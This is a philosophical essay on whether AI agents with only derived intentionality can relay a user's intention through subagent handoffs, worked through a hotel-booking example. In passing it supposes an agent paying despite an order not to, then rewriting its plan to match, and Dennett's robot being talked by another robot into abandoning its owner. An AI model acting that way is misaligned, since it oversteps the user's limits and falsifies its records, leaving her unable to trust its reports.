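# Derived Intentionality and the Relay of a Human Intention Through AI Agents

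## What would have to be passed on

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief, a map or a postcard can be about Paris, but Paris itself is not about anything. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing does not get from anything else's thoughts or uses. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because someone with a mind made it, uses it or reads it that way. A letter's intentionality is derived because its ink gets its meaning from people who write and read the language.

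Philosophers have argued since at least the 1980s over whether a machine could ever have meaning of its own, or only the borrowed kind that a letter gets from its writer. The dispute now has practical consequences because people give requests to AI systems that pass them on to other AI systems. If the systems in between have only borrowed meaning, does the person's intention still reach the last one, or does each system, by restating the request, add purposes that nobody held?

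### A hotel near the clinic

Suppose a user writes to an AI agent: "Find a quiet hotel near the clinic for my mother's operation. Hold a room, but don't pay until I say so." She named the clinic and the dates earlier in the conversation. The agent splits the job between two helpers. It writes to the first: "List hotels within 800 metres of St Anne's Clinic that guests rate 8 or higher for quiet." The helper finds the Hotel Linden. The agent then writes to the second helper, which can operate the booking site: "Reserve one room at the Hotel Linden for 14 and 15 May. Do not submit payment until the user approves." The user sees neither message, and she never mentioned 800 metres or a rating of 8.

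Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models that use tools on their own in a loop, in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The lead agent receives the user's request and gives parts of the work to subagents. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task or message to the next. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes over the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts that design with one in which a manager stays in charge and calls in specialists for bounded jobs. The hotel chain has a manager, but the wider sense of "handoff" covers both designs because messages pass between agents in each. Several coding tools already support subagents, and the programmer Simon Willison listed seven in March 2026.

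Agents hand work to each other as text, most of it newly written. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in every deployed system of this kind communicate in natural language, though researchers are trying out ways to send a model's internal states instead. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an ordinary subagent starts with none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes it only a prompt written for the occasion. A subagent can also start subagents of its own. When a subagent finishes, the parent receives its final message and may summarise it before replying to the user. The booking subagent therefore knows about the mother only if the lead agent mentioned her in the prompt, which it didn't do in the example.

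### Intention and intentionality

The words "intention" and "intentionality" look related, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats the resemblance as a persistent source of purely terminological confusion. An intention is a person's commitment to doing something or getting it done. Intentionality is the aboutness that intentions share with beliefs, wishes, sentences and maps. The user's intention to get a room has intentionality because it is about a room. Her belief that the clinic is on a hill also has intentionality, because it is about the clinic, but it is not an intention. Intentions are connected to intentionality only because they are among the things that have it and, as Speaks puts it, are no more essential to it than beliefs are.

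A person's desire can be about something that does not exist. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of wanting a two-ton diamond. The user can likewise want a quiet hotel near the clinic when the neighbourhood has none. Her request is still specific enough that it can fail, and an honest agent would report that failure rather than substitute the nearest noisy hotel.

Strictly speaking, a user's intention stays with her and only a message travels. The message relays her intention if whoever acts on it does what she wanted done, and does it because she wanted it.

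### Content, force and the shopping list

The content of a message is what it expresses or is about, apart from how anyone uses it. It includes more than the thing the message refers to. Suppose the Linden is the only quiet hotel near the clinic. "The quiet hotel near the clinic" and "the Hotel Linden" refer to the same building but differ in content. If builders start drilling next door on the 13th, an agent working from the user's description will look elsewhere, but an agent working from the name will book the Linden anyway, and the noise may keep her awake.

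Force is what someone uses a message to do, such as order, ask, promise or report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* has the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat with the same content. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), writes this structure as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content. If p is that the room stays unpaid until the user approves, one speaker can order p, another can predict it, and a third can ask whether it is true.

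The Stanford Encyclopedia argues against trying to preserve an order's force by writing it into the content, as in "The user orders that nobody pay yet." The longer sentence also has a content, which a speaker puts forward with some force, perhaps as an assertion. Writing in that force too ("I assert that the user orders...") only produces another sentence with the same problem, and so on without end. If the booking subagent receives "The user ordered us not to pay," it has therefore received a report of an order. A sensible reader will obey it, but something besides the words has to lead it to do so.

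The standard illustration of this is a shopping list from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Frost (2012) quotes the passage at length in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes around town with a list, which expresses his intention if he wrote it himself but is an order if his wife gave it to him. A detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In Searle's retelling, the items are beans, butter, bacon and bread, and the shopper and the detective leave the shop with identical lists.

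The lists have the same content but serve different purposes. If the man bought pork chops and the detective wrote "bacon", the detective can fix the record by changing the word. If the shopper's list says "bacon" and he comes home with pork chops, changing the list doesn't fix the mistake, because the mistake is in what he did. In Anscombe's version he buys margarine instead of butter, and she remarks that he would hardly answer his wife by correcting the word on the list.

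Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. A record has to match the world, whereas an order or an intention is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The conditions of satisfaction are what must be true for the two to match. The user's request is satisfied if a quiet hotel near the clinic is holding a room and no payment has been made without her approval. Many philosophers add that an intention is satisfied only if the result comes about because of it. If the clinic's staff had already reserved a room for her mother as a courtesy, the user would have what she wanted, but the agents would not have carried out her intention.

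Suppose the booking site charges her card anyway. The subagent's report, "Room reserved, not paid", is a record, and it is now false, so it should be rewritten. The instruction not to pay is an order, and rewriting it would not correct the mistake, because somebody would still have to get the money back. An agent could confuse the two when working from a written plan, such as the one Anthropic's lead agent saves to consult later. If it changed "hold" to "pay" in the plan after paying, it would be treating an order as a record, like a detective's notes.

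Frost thinks direction of fit is a hopeless idea. It requires the two directions to be one relation read both ways, and Frost argues that belief and intention don't mirror each other like that. But Frost keeps Anscombe's distinction between a mistake in judgement and a mistake in performance, which is all the hotel case requires.

### Five things that could arrive

Five things might have to reach the booking subagent: the user's words, their content, their force, the restriction (a limit on how the task may be done, here no payment before approval) and the reason, which is her mother's operation. An agent can easily pass on some of these without the others.

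Even an exact copy of the user's words can lose or change their meaning. If the lead agent pastes the user's two sentences, unaltered, into the prompt of a subagent that has seen nothing else, "the clinic" no longer picks out any particular clinic. The word "I" causes a worse problem, because in a message from the lead agent, "don't pay until I say so" reads as though the lead agent, rather than the user, must approve the payment. Anthropic's engineers ran into a milder version of the problem when their lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

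The instruction "Do not submit payment until the user approves" shares few words with what she wrote, but it serves her better than the exact copy does.

An instruction's content can arrive with its force weakened. "The user mentioned that she'd like to approve the payment" still includes the approval, but as a preference. Searle counts strength among the ways forces differ, as in the difference between suggesting a trip to the cinema and insisting on it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs that still mention a missing approval but present it as a formality. Force also depends on the speaker's standing. Searle says that a general who asks a private to clean up the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks the general to do so is making a suggestion or a request. The booking subagent therefore needs some idea of who gave the instruction, as well as what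 it is.

The restriction on payment is a piece of content with its own force. It should be listed separately because the task can appear to succeed without it. If the lead agent drops "near the clinic", the search returns hotels across town and somebody notices. If it drops the line about payment, the user gets a quiet room on the right street and finds out only from her card statement. Some messages can omit the restriction without losing anything, such as those to the search subagent, which cannot pay for anything.

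The reason for the request may also have to be passed on. The lead agent left it out and the booking still went through, but if the site offers two rooms, one on the fourth floor with no lift and one at street level beside a bus stop, the instruction as written does not settle the choice. Knowing about the operation helps only partly, because the original request never made clear whether the mother will sleep there or the daughter who is visiting her. The user also gave no reason for the restriction. Perhaps the surgeon may move the date, or money is tight. An agent that assumes "she is still comparing prices" may look for somewhere cheaper, which nobody in the story wants it to do.

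### The carrier and the interpreter

An agent in the middle of such a chain can be pictured as a carrier or as an interpreter. A carrier delivers a sealed letter, which still means what its sender meant even if the carrier doesn't know what it says or can't read the language. If agents are carriers, having only derived intentionality doesn't prevent them from relaying an intention, since letters also have only derived intentionality and still convey what their senders meant. An interpreter opens the letter, reads it and writes a new one to the next person, who receives the message in the interpreter's wording, with any additions or omissions the interpreter chose to make.

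Engineers build systems of both sorts. Anthropic offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, and in OpenAI's handoffs the next agent by default sees the entire previous history. The receiving agent then has the user's own sentences and enough context to work out which clinic she meant and who "I" is. An ordinary subagent instead gets a new prompt written by the delegating agent, which acts as an interpreter. Telling an interpreter to act as a carrier is unreliable. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes agents that were told to copy the user's prompt verbatim and still lost parts of it after several delegations.

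The carrier picture has a limit, because someone eventually has to interpret the request. A booking site has fields for dates and a price range but none for "quiet, because of my mother", so at the last link, if not before, an agent must turn the request into something the site accepts. A sealed letter only postpones the interpreting until then, but this is still useful because the last agent can check its reading against the original.

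The interpreter picture has a deeper difficulty. A human interpreter understands the letter and means the words of the new one. If the lead agent has only derived intentionality, its new sentence must get its meaning from somebody else, and the user neither wrote nor read "guests rate 8 or higher for quiet". Dennett and Haugeland state the traditional view that what representations mean depends on what people mean by using them. Those people could be the user, who started the process, the company that built the model, or English speakers at large, who gave the words their ordinary sense. English speakers can settle what "8 or higher" means, but not whether 8 is what the user wanted.

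## Where Searle and Haugeland say a machine's meaning comes from

John Searle holds that only minds have meaning of their own. Other things get it from minds or only seem to have it. He illustrates this with three sentences about thirst, which Jafarov (2019) presents together in *Intentionality and Perception*, a dissertation on Searle. Somebody who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" is reporting a real desire for water. Searle calls the aboutness of that desire intrinsic, his usual word for original. A French sentence meaning "I am very thirsty" is also literally about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech for the way a dry lawn soaks up water. Searle calls such cases as-if intentionality and thinks they involve no intentionality.

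The hotel example contains all three kinds of intentionality. The user's wish for a quiet room is intrinsic, and the sentence she types has derived intentionality. If an engineer remarks that the booking subagent "is trying to get a room", Searle would class the remark with talk of a thirsty lawn. For Searle, then, talk of an agent's aims is only a manner of speaking, but the agent's text can have real meaning if it gets that meaning from somebody.

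Searle thinks it would be absurd to give up the line between intrinsic and as-if cases. Everything follows the laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, as if it were carrying out a project. Without the line, he argues, everything in the universe would count as mental. (Dennett rejects the whole division.)

### How a speaker gives marks a meaning

Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) treats meaning as a problem of getting "from the physics to the semantics", a phrase Horst quotes in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996). Sounds and ink are physical, so something has to give them meaning before they can be about a hotel, for example.

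The user who types "Hold a room, but don't pay until I say so" starts with a wish. Its conditions of satisfaction are that somebody holds a room and nobody pays before she agrees. When she types, she also intends certain letters to appear on the screen. That intention succeeds once they appear, as it would if she were only testing her keyboard.

According to Searle, the difference is a further intention about the letters themselves. She intends them to have the same conditions of satisfaction as her wish. Searle describes this as imposing conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction, because the letters on the screen, which her intention to type required, now have conditions of their own. Since they make up an order, they are satisfied only if the agent holds the room at least partly because she told it to.

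Searle's example is a soldier who raises his arm to tell a comrade on another hill that the enemy has retreated, as they had arranged. He might have made the same movement to stretch. The raised arm means something only because he intends it to be right or wrong depending on whether the enemy has retreated.

Searle treats wanting the reader to recognise what the writer means as a separate intention, which he connects with communication rather than meaning. People can mean what they write in a diary that nobody else will open. Meaning something doesn't require sincerity either. If the user had no mother and no trip and was only trying out the agent, her sentence would still have the conditions of satisfaction she gave it.

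Her own prompt is therefore the easy case. She chose the words and meant them, and they keep that meaning when a program copies them from one machine to another. The lead agent's message to the search subagent is harder to explain: "List hotels within 800 metres of St Anne's Clinic that guests rate 8 or higher for quiet." Someone must have given those words their conditions of satisfaction, and the obvious candidate is the agent that wrote them.

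### Why Searle rules out the agent

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. He follows its rules to identify symbols by their shapes and choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the incoming symbols "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them. Searle concludes that running the program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either, since he has everything the program could give a computer.

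Some critics replied that the man is only part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Someone who accepts the critics' reply could also argue that a chain of agents understands a request even though no single agent does. Searle would presumably give the same answer.

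Suppose one of the slips leaving the room is an instruction to list quiet hotels near a clinic. The man can intend to produce those marks, and he succeeds. But he can't intend that a list of hotels should satisfy them, because he doesn't know they concern hotels, and Searle's account of meaning depends on that intention. For Searle, whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it, use it, send in its input or interpret its output.

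Searle sometimes writes as if the symbols in a computer had no meaning at all. Horst thinks this confuses how a machine handles symbols with whether the symbols have meaning. In the phrase "formal symbol manipulation", the word "formal" describes the manipulation. The machine's operations don't depend on what the symbols mean, but the symbols can still have meaning. An accountant's spreadsheet adds up rents without understanding what rent is, and the result is still the total rent.

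John Haugeland, a philosopher who wrote about artificial intelligence from the late 1970s, built his early account around this separation. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) defines a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is like a game in that it has tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves are legal, and nothing outside the game affects it. Peg solitaire, for example, is the same game whether you play it with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters. Haugeland also describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that is formally identical to peg solitaire. Algebra is formal too, although its tokens mean something, because its rules don't depend on what they mean.

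Haugeland's "semantic engine" is an automatic system that manipulates tokens by rules, and whose moves also make sense once somebody interprets the tokens. If its designers get the rules right, sensible output follows. On the view he sets out, people give the tokens their meaning, as they do with writing or smoke signals, and a computer means no more by its tokens than a book does by its sentences. Understanding in the full sense would require meaning that wasn't given by people in this way.

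### From the encyclopedia to the chess computer

Dennett and Haugeland show how easily this verdict extends from books to machines. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. If someone puts its text into a computer and turns the index into a question-answering system, a naive user might think a person was answering. But the system is still a tool, and its only goal is the artificial one of answering correctly. A chess computer has the goals of beating its opponent and hiding what it "knows". Some of its internal states represent the position on the board, and some of its processes explore possible continuations. By the same reasoning, though, it is surely still our toy, and its intentionality is still derived.

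Dennett and Haugeland call this a "persuasive theme (it is not really an argument)", and they are right. Each step adds something that might have mattered, such as goals of the machine's own or states that track a changing situation, but the conclusion stays the same. Nothing in the sequence explains why no further addition could change it.

The examples do move progressively further from human authorship, though. A person wrote every sentence in the encyclopedia, and the question-answering system returns those sentences. Nobody foresaw the position on move thirty of a particular chess game, but the designers decided in advance how the machine's states would stand for pieces and squares, and that decision covers every position the machine will reach. No person wrote the lead agent's sentence about the 800 metres, and no designer drew up a table pairing each possible message with a meaning.

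### Who could have meant the second message

Horst uses a detective story to separate the possible sources of meaning. A poisoned lawyer writes one word, PAIN, before he dies. Inspector Lestrade takes it as an expression of agony. Sherlock Holmes learns that the lawyer's French housekeeper is his only heir and bakes the household's bread, and remembers that *pain* is French for bread. Horst says that asking what the word means mixes several questions: what the conventions of English or French allow it to mean, what the lawyer intended, and what each detective took it to mean. He adds a fourth, what the word could mean under some convention that people might adopt, but this can't settle anything because under a suitable convention any object could mean anything.

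The user is the natural candidate for the lawyer's role. To have meant the second message, she would need to have intended its words to be satisfied by a list of hotels that guests rate 8 or higher, yet she has never seen the words and may not know that subagents exist. Perhaps she has a blanket intention that whatever the agent writes while doing her errand should count as coming from her, much as people sometimes sign blank forms. But if the agent had mistakenly written "St Anne's Chapel", she would count as having meant the chapel under that intention. If she intends to adopt only what fits her request, the chapel is excluded, but it remains unclear whether she meant the 8, because her request neither supports it nor rules it out.

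Searle also writes that tools are extensions of our purposes. The lead agent's message is part of a tool that serves the user's purpose, which explains what the message is for. But that purpose can give the message a function without giving it content, just as a hammer serves its owner's purposes without being about anything.

Developers do mean some sentences that they never see. A bank's programmer who writes a template that reads "Your balance is", followed by a blank, has settled what would make every completed letter true. The designers of a car's fuel gauge, an example the philosopher Jeff Speaks mentions, can likewise fix what each position of the needle means about the petrol in the tank. But a language model has no template for hotel searches. Its developer could only have intended something very general, such as that its sentences should mean what they ordinarily mean in English.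 That intention is reasonable, but it adds nothing to what English already provides. The developer also knew nothing about the clinic, and so can't have had a view about how quiet was quiet enough.

English itself is a better candidate for the source of the meaning. Speaks describes a well-developed theory, going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that an expression's meaning in a community depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, when they use it. Critics object that people use language in private thought, and even in ordinary conversation, without the intentions the theory requires. Still, some version of it would explain how a sentence that nobody has ever written can have a meaning. Enough people have meant things by "hotels", "within" and "metres" for the new combination to be intelligible without anyone in the community having to intend anything about this particular booking.

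But nobody in the community is asking for hotels either. The grammar shows that the sentence is the kind people use to give instructions, but not that anyone is giving one. The sentence would get the same meaning from English if it appeared in a phrasebook.

Searle thought that meaning requires both suitable words and an intention. The Open University's *Language and thought* discusses an objection he made to Grice, in which Italian troops capture an American soldier who wants them to believe he is German. He recites the only German he knows, a line of poetry asking whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He intends to convey that he is a German soldier and to have his captors recognise this intention, but his words don't mean "I am a German soldier". Searle concludes that an intention can't make words mean whatever the speaker likes. The lead agent's message has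 the opposite defect, because its words are suitable but no speaker means anything by them.

The last candidate is a person who reads the message afterwards, perhaps an engineer going through the logs. The engineer would have to recognize the marks as English and understand them as an instruction to find quiet hotels. Searle's list does include the people who interpret a computer's output, but this interpretation comes too late, because the subagent has already searched, and most such messages never get a human reader. Readers also disagree, as Lestrade and Holmes did over PAIN. Horst points out that each would have read it as he did even if the dying man had been scribbling letters at random, so their readings don't show that he meant anything. An engineer who opens the log is trying to find out what the message meant, and could not misread it if the reading created its meaning.

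On Searle's account, then, the second message has a meaning in English, but nobody meant it. It has the form of an instruction and affects what the subagent does, but nobody has given an instruction about the 8. The lead agent also used its own words when it wrote "Do not submit payment until the user approves", but a person had already set that sentence's conditions of satisfaction when she wrote that nobody should pay until she said so.

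### What Haugeland came to require

Someone might say that the lead agent itself means the message. Haugeland thought more than Searle did about what that would require, and his answer changed over time.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland contrasts his early criticism of language-processing programs with Searle's. He had noted that the programs failed and tried to explain why, whereas Searle's argument was meant to hold even if they had succeeded. The difference matters more now that language models handle ordinary English well, because the failures Haugeland noted are no longer much evidence about them.

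Haugeland's deeper complaint, which he made in 1979, was that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He developed the remark into a theory in essays of the 1990s, collected in *Having Thought* (1998). A chess player might see her bishop on a black square, though it started on white. She uses an everyday skill to recognise the piece, but the rules of chess make what she sees impossible. She checks whether it really is a bishop and asks whether somebody knocked the table, and if nothing explains it, she has to admit that what is going on isn't chess. For Haugeland, this refusal to accept the impossible is what makes her thoughts about the bishop answerable to the bishop. He calls it commitment, and nobody else can have it for her.

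Agreeing with other people is no substitute for caring whether something is true. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's objection to theories on which a community's habits determine what counts as a mistake. He calls it a fatal flaw that such theories can't make sense of everybody being consistently wrong about something. For example, every guest of the Hotel Linden might have rated it quiet because they all stayed in winter, when the bar next door was closed. Someone who cares whether the hotel is quiet will treat the ratings as evidence that could be wrong, while someone who only wants to match what people say has no reason to look further.

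Haugeland says in *Two Dogmas of Rationalism* that philosophers misunderstand love and integrity, as well as commitment, when they take the mind to be only intellect.

It is unclear whether the lead agent would qualify. Suppose it finds a rating of 8.4 and three reviews that complain about a nightclub. A good agent will probably notice the conflict and look for more evidence, which is some of what Haugeland's chess player does. It is much less clear that the agent has anything at stake. If the room is noisy, the user loses sleep and the developer may lose a customer. An opponent can therefore say that the checking is only as-if commitment, and a transcript of it wouldn't prove otherwise. But on Haugeland's view an agent's conduct is relevant, especially whether it sticks to a standard when dropping it would be easier. Better conduct wouldn't persuade Searle. He allows that a machine could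 think, since he regards the brain as one, but he requires causal powers equal to the brain's and denies that a program could supply them.

### Two meanings of "derived"

Horst's main criticism is that "derived intentionality" is ambiguous. In one sense, a symbol's meaning is derived if something else had the same meaning first and thereby helped cause the symbol to have it. In the other, "meaning" refers to different properties in symbols and in minds, and the one in symbols can only be explained by reference to the one in minds. Horst compares this second sense to the word "healthy", an example from Aristotle. Food is called healthy because it keeps people in good health, not because the food itself is in good health.

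Horst suspects that Searle had the causal sense in mind, and on that reading he finds the argument incomplete. Searle shows that familiar symbols, such as utterances and inscriptions, get their meaning from people, but not that all symbols must. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for instance, accepted most of what Searle said about public language but held that the mind also contains symbols that give thoughts their meaning and don't get their own from anyone's interpretation. Horst says Searle also doesn't argue for the claim that mental states get their meaning from nothing else.

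The second message seems to be an even bigger problem for the causal sense. Horst defines intrinsic meaning as any meaning a thing has without deriving it. The user's request helped to cause the words "for quiet", and she had quiet in mind. But nobody in the story ever had the thought that guests should rate the hotel 8 or higher. If no earlier thought or sentence had that content, then by Horst's definition the message has it intrinsically, which Searle would firmly reject.

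He could reply that each word gets its meaning from generations of speakers and that grammar combines the words, so the sentence doesn't need an earlier source with exactly the same content. This seems a good explanation of what the sentence means in English, but it doesn't identify anyone who meant it, and neither did the search for an author.

Searle could also use "derived" in the other sense, in which a sentence is meaningful because of its relations to people who use, write or read it, just as food is healthy because of what it does for bodies. Horst thinks an objection based on this sense could be more damaging to computer theories of the mind, though he finds only hints of it in Searle. It would also help Searle with the burden of proof, since Horst grants that symbols acquire meaning, as far as we know, only when someone interprets them.

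### Carrying and composing

If symbols are meaningful in the way that food is healthy, their meaning depends on their relation to people, and passing through a machine doesn't remove it. When an agent forwards a user's prompt unaltered, the user's relation to those words stays the same. Searle and Haugeland could both deny that the agent understands any of the prompt and still agree that her request arrived, as long as the recipient had enough context to read it.

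Problems begin when the carrier writes its own message, and only parts of that message cause them. The agent's rewording preserves the user's ban on payment. "Within 800 metres" is more doubtful, because the user said "near" and might accept 800 metres as a fair reading, but might also have been happy with a kilometre of flat pavement. The score of 8 for quiet is further from anything she said. If the subagent leaves out a silent guesthouse because too few guests have rated it, it will have followed the lead agent's message exactly, but the user will never learn that she could have had the room she asked for.

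## Dennett's case that all purposes are derived

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) argues in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that people get their meaning from natural selection much as machines get theirs from people. This contradicts Searle and Haugeland, who both assume that the user, at least, has meaning of her own to pass on. If Dennett is right, the lead agent's lack of original intentionality can't be what stops an intention from getting through, because the user lacks it too.

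The essay grew out of a conversation between Dennett and Jerry Fodor about how anything can misrepresent the world. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Fodor said the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett had thought Fodor agreed with him on this point, and he set out to show that the vending machine was relevant.

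### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett describes an American vending machine that contains a device for recognising quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain slugs also put it into Q, and then we say it has made a mistake. Physically, nothing has gone wrong, since the slug triggers Q by the same laws as the quarter. The device counts as a fallible quarter detector, rather than a faultless detector of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

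Someone then ships the detector to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two. A Panamanian drinks company can therefore use the detector without altering it. The quarter-balboa, which counted as a slug in the US, is now the right coin, and the US quarter is a slug. Both coins still put the detector into the same physical state as before, but the error is now accepting a US quarter.

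Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Dennett thinks the change depends on what somebody selected the device for. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose it to detect quarter-balboas, even its first acceptance of one is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it for that purpose.

Messages can move in the same way. Suppose the lead agent saves the line "Do not submit payment until the user approves" in a file of useful instructions, and next month an agent that books travel for a company finds it there. A click from a finance department would not have counted as approval for the original hotel booking, but it may be the approval the line requires for the company's bookings. If an engineer deliberately reused the line, it has a new purpose, and the finance department can give the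 required approval. If the agent merely loaded an old file, nobody has given the line a purpose in its new setting, and the agent should find out whose approval is needed before relying on the line.

The comparison is limited because state Q has no meaning apart from its job, whereas "payment" and "approves" keep their English meanings in any job. The move changes who "the user" is and what would count as disobeying, but it can't turn the sentence into an unrelated instruction.

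Dennett also weakens the role of selection later in the essay. He says that the franchise-holder might be a fool, and that someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch or a superb paperweight. He thinks we usually do better to judge what a thing is for by what it does well than by what its maker announced. That is sensible for watches, but it is a poor way to interpret orders, because "do not pay" would still be an order not to pay even if agents regularly responded to it by paying.

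### The robot that guards a sleeper

The machine in Dennett's next example has far more to do. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries. Your children will die long before then, and you can't count on distant descendants to take an interest. You could build a fixed installation in a promising spot, but someone might put a freeway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move out of danger.

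You will be unconscious the whole time, so you can't steer the robot. You also can't write out every instruction in advance, because you don't know what the robot will meet. It has to make its own plans as circumstances change. It must recognise sources of energy and anticipate threats, and if other people have had the same idea, it must work out whether to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It will derive secondary goals from its situation and what that situation means for its main task of preserving you. Some of these goals may take a century to pursue, and some will be unwise. The robot may even destroy itself because another robot has persuaded it to put a different mission first.

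The robot might spend the 2290s guarding a dam as its part of an alliance. It would do so only because you wanted to wake up in 2401, but you never wanted a dam guarded or even thought about one. The robot's purpose is derived and also new. "Guests rate 8 or higher for quiet" is a small purpose of the same kind.

The robot's attempt to keep you alive can lead it into an alliance that keeps the capsule running or one that ends up killing you. So tracing an aim back to the person it came from doesn't show that the person would accept it. Similarly, if the lead agent paid early to secure a good room, it could trace the payment back to the user's request, but she would still be right to complain.

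The hotel case differs from Dennett's in one helpful way, because the user can be consulted. She doesn't see the messages between the agents, but her restriction requires them to come back to her before they pay, whatever else they decide. The robot's sleeping owner has no similar safeguard.

### From genes to people

According to Dennett, anyone who agrees with Fodor about artefacts must say that the robot only acts as if it sees, plans and decides, however well it does so. Dennett then draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1976 described living things as survival machines for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes can't act quickly or knowledgeably on their own behalf, and over a very long time they came to have bodies and brains that do it for them. People can ignore their genes' interests, for example by deciding not to have children, just as the robot can neglect its sleeper.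 Dennett argues that if the robot has only derived intentionality because of where its purposes came from, then so do we.

Dennett admits that this looks odd. Genes want nothing and design nothing, so talk of their aims seems to be a perfect example of as-if intentionality. He says the designing is done by natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. But natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts persisted because they circulate blood, not because their beating has a captivating rhythm. Dennett thinks such reasons existed long before anything could represent them. He concludes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, and that what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

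This is a good argument against the view that a machine's meaning must be borrowed because somebody built the machine for a purpose, which the line of thought from the encyclopedia to the chess computer assumed. It is a weaker argument against Searle. His Chinese room argument would work just as well if the rulebook had evolved, because he cares what a brain can do, not how it came about.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa find four possible conclusions in Dennett's discussion: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds don't differ, and that nothing has original intentionality. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The four are also hard to combine. If people have only the derived kind, the two kinds must differ. Dennett also writes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does,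 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing has it.

Adams and Aizawa also deny that genes use our representations. A map is about Paris because people who can think about Paris draw it and read it, but genes don't use anyone's beliefs about Paris. Natural selection cannot supply the meaning in place of a map-reader, because by Dennett's own account it has no thoughts.

Human beliefs could therefore exist because of natural selection and still have original meaning. Dennett has shown that original meaning would have a mindless history, but not that people lack it.

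In *Against Derived Intentionality*, David Cole criticizes the other half of the distinction. He puts beliefs, desires, sentences, stories, paintings and photographs in a single class of things that represent. If they all share one property, then a sentence that gets its content from a person is about a hotel room in the same sense as her wish was. Adams and Aizawa are surprisingly close to this view. Menary (2010) discusses their concession that derived and underived content differ only in how things come to have them. On that view, derived content is good enough for a relay wherever there is someone to derive it from.

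### When two readings fit equally well

Dennett's boldest claim is that when two interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact about meaning decides between them. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the invisible explosive gas in their marshes. So far, all the glug they have encountered has been methane. Visitors show them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means gaseous hydrocarbon, but nothing they have said or done favours either reading. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers think there is still a fact about what they meant, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no such fact. Once the visitors teach them some chemistry, the tribe will have to mean one thing or the other, but that will change what they mean.

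The user's "near the clinic" may be like "glug". She has probably never compared 800 metres uphill with a kilometre on the flat. If the agent asks and she chooses the flat kilometre, she may be deciding then rather than reporting what she already meant. But she does know who will sleep in the room. Her two sentences fit both the mother and the daughter, but other things she has said and done would probably reveal which one she meant. Dennett's claim is about ties that remain when all the evidence about a person is in. An agent that sees only her message can easily conclude that her intention is unsettled when the agent just lacks information.

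Dennett also denies that people have special authority over what their own thoughts mean. His robot's reports on its internal states would probably be the best evidence available, but they could be mistaken. The same would go for the user if she said afterwards that by "quiet" she had meant a room facing the courtyard. She does have the authority to ask for a courtyard room now, but that would be a new request, and it wouldn't show that the agents had disobeyed the old one.

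On this view, a relay succeeds to the extent that the final act fits the best interpretation of the user's original request. No inner item travels from the user to the booking site, and what the agents in between understood matters only if it affects the result. Success comes in degrees, and "near" is partly indeterminate, so a room 850 metres away might be a fair fit. But no sensible reading of "don't pay until I say so" allows an agent to pay unasked.

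Fitting the request isn't enough, since the courtesy booking by the clinic's staff would fit it too. The request also has to cause the result. Dennett can add this condition without much trouble, since he already distinguishes what natural selection happens to preserve from what it preserves for a reason.

The word "best" causes more trouble. A frog will snap at a lead pellet. The signal from its eye was wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means only "dark moving patch", and an interpreter who adds enough alternatives to the meaning can ensure that the frog never errs. Dennett favours generous interpretations, on which the signal does something useful. He cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who asked why so many animals have special wiring for detecting vertical symmetry. Little in nature looks vertically symmetrical except another animal facing you, so Dennett takes the signal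 to mean roughly that someone is looking at you.

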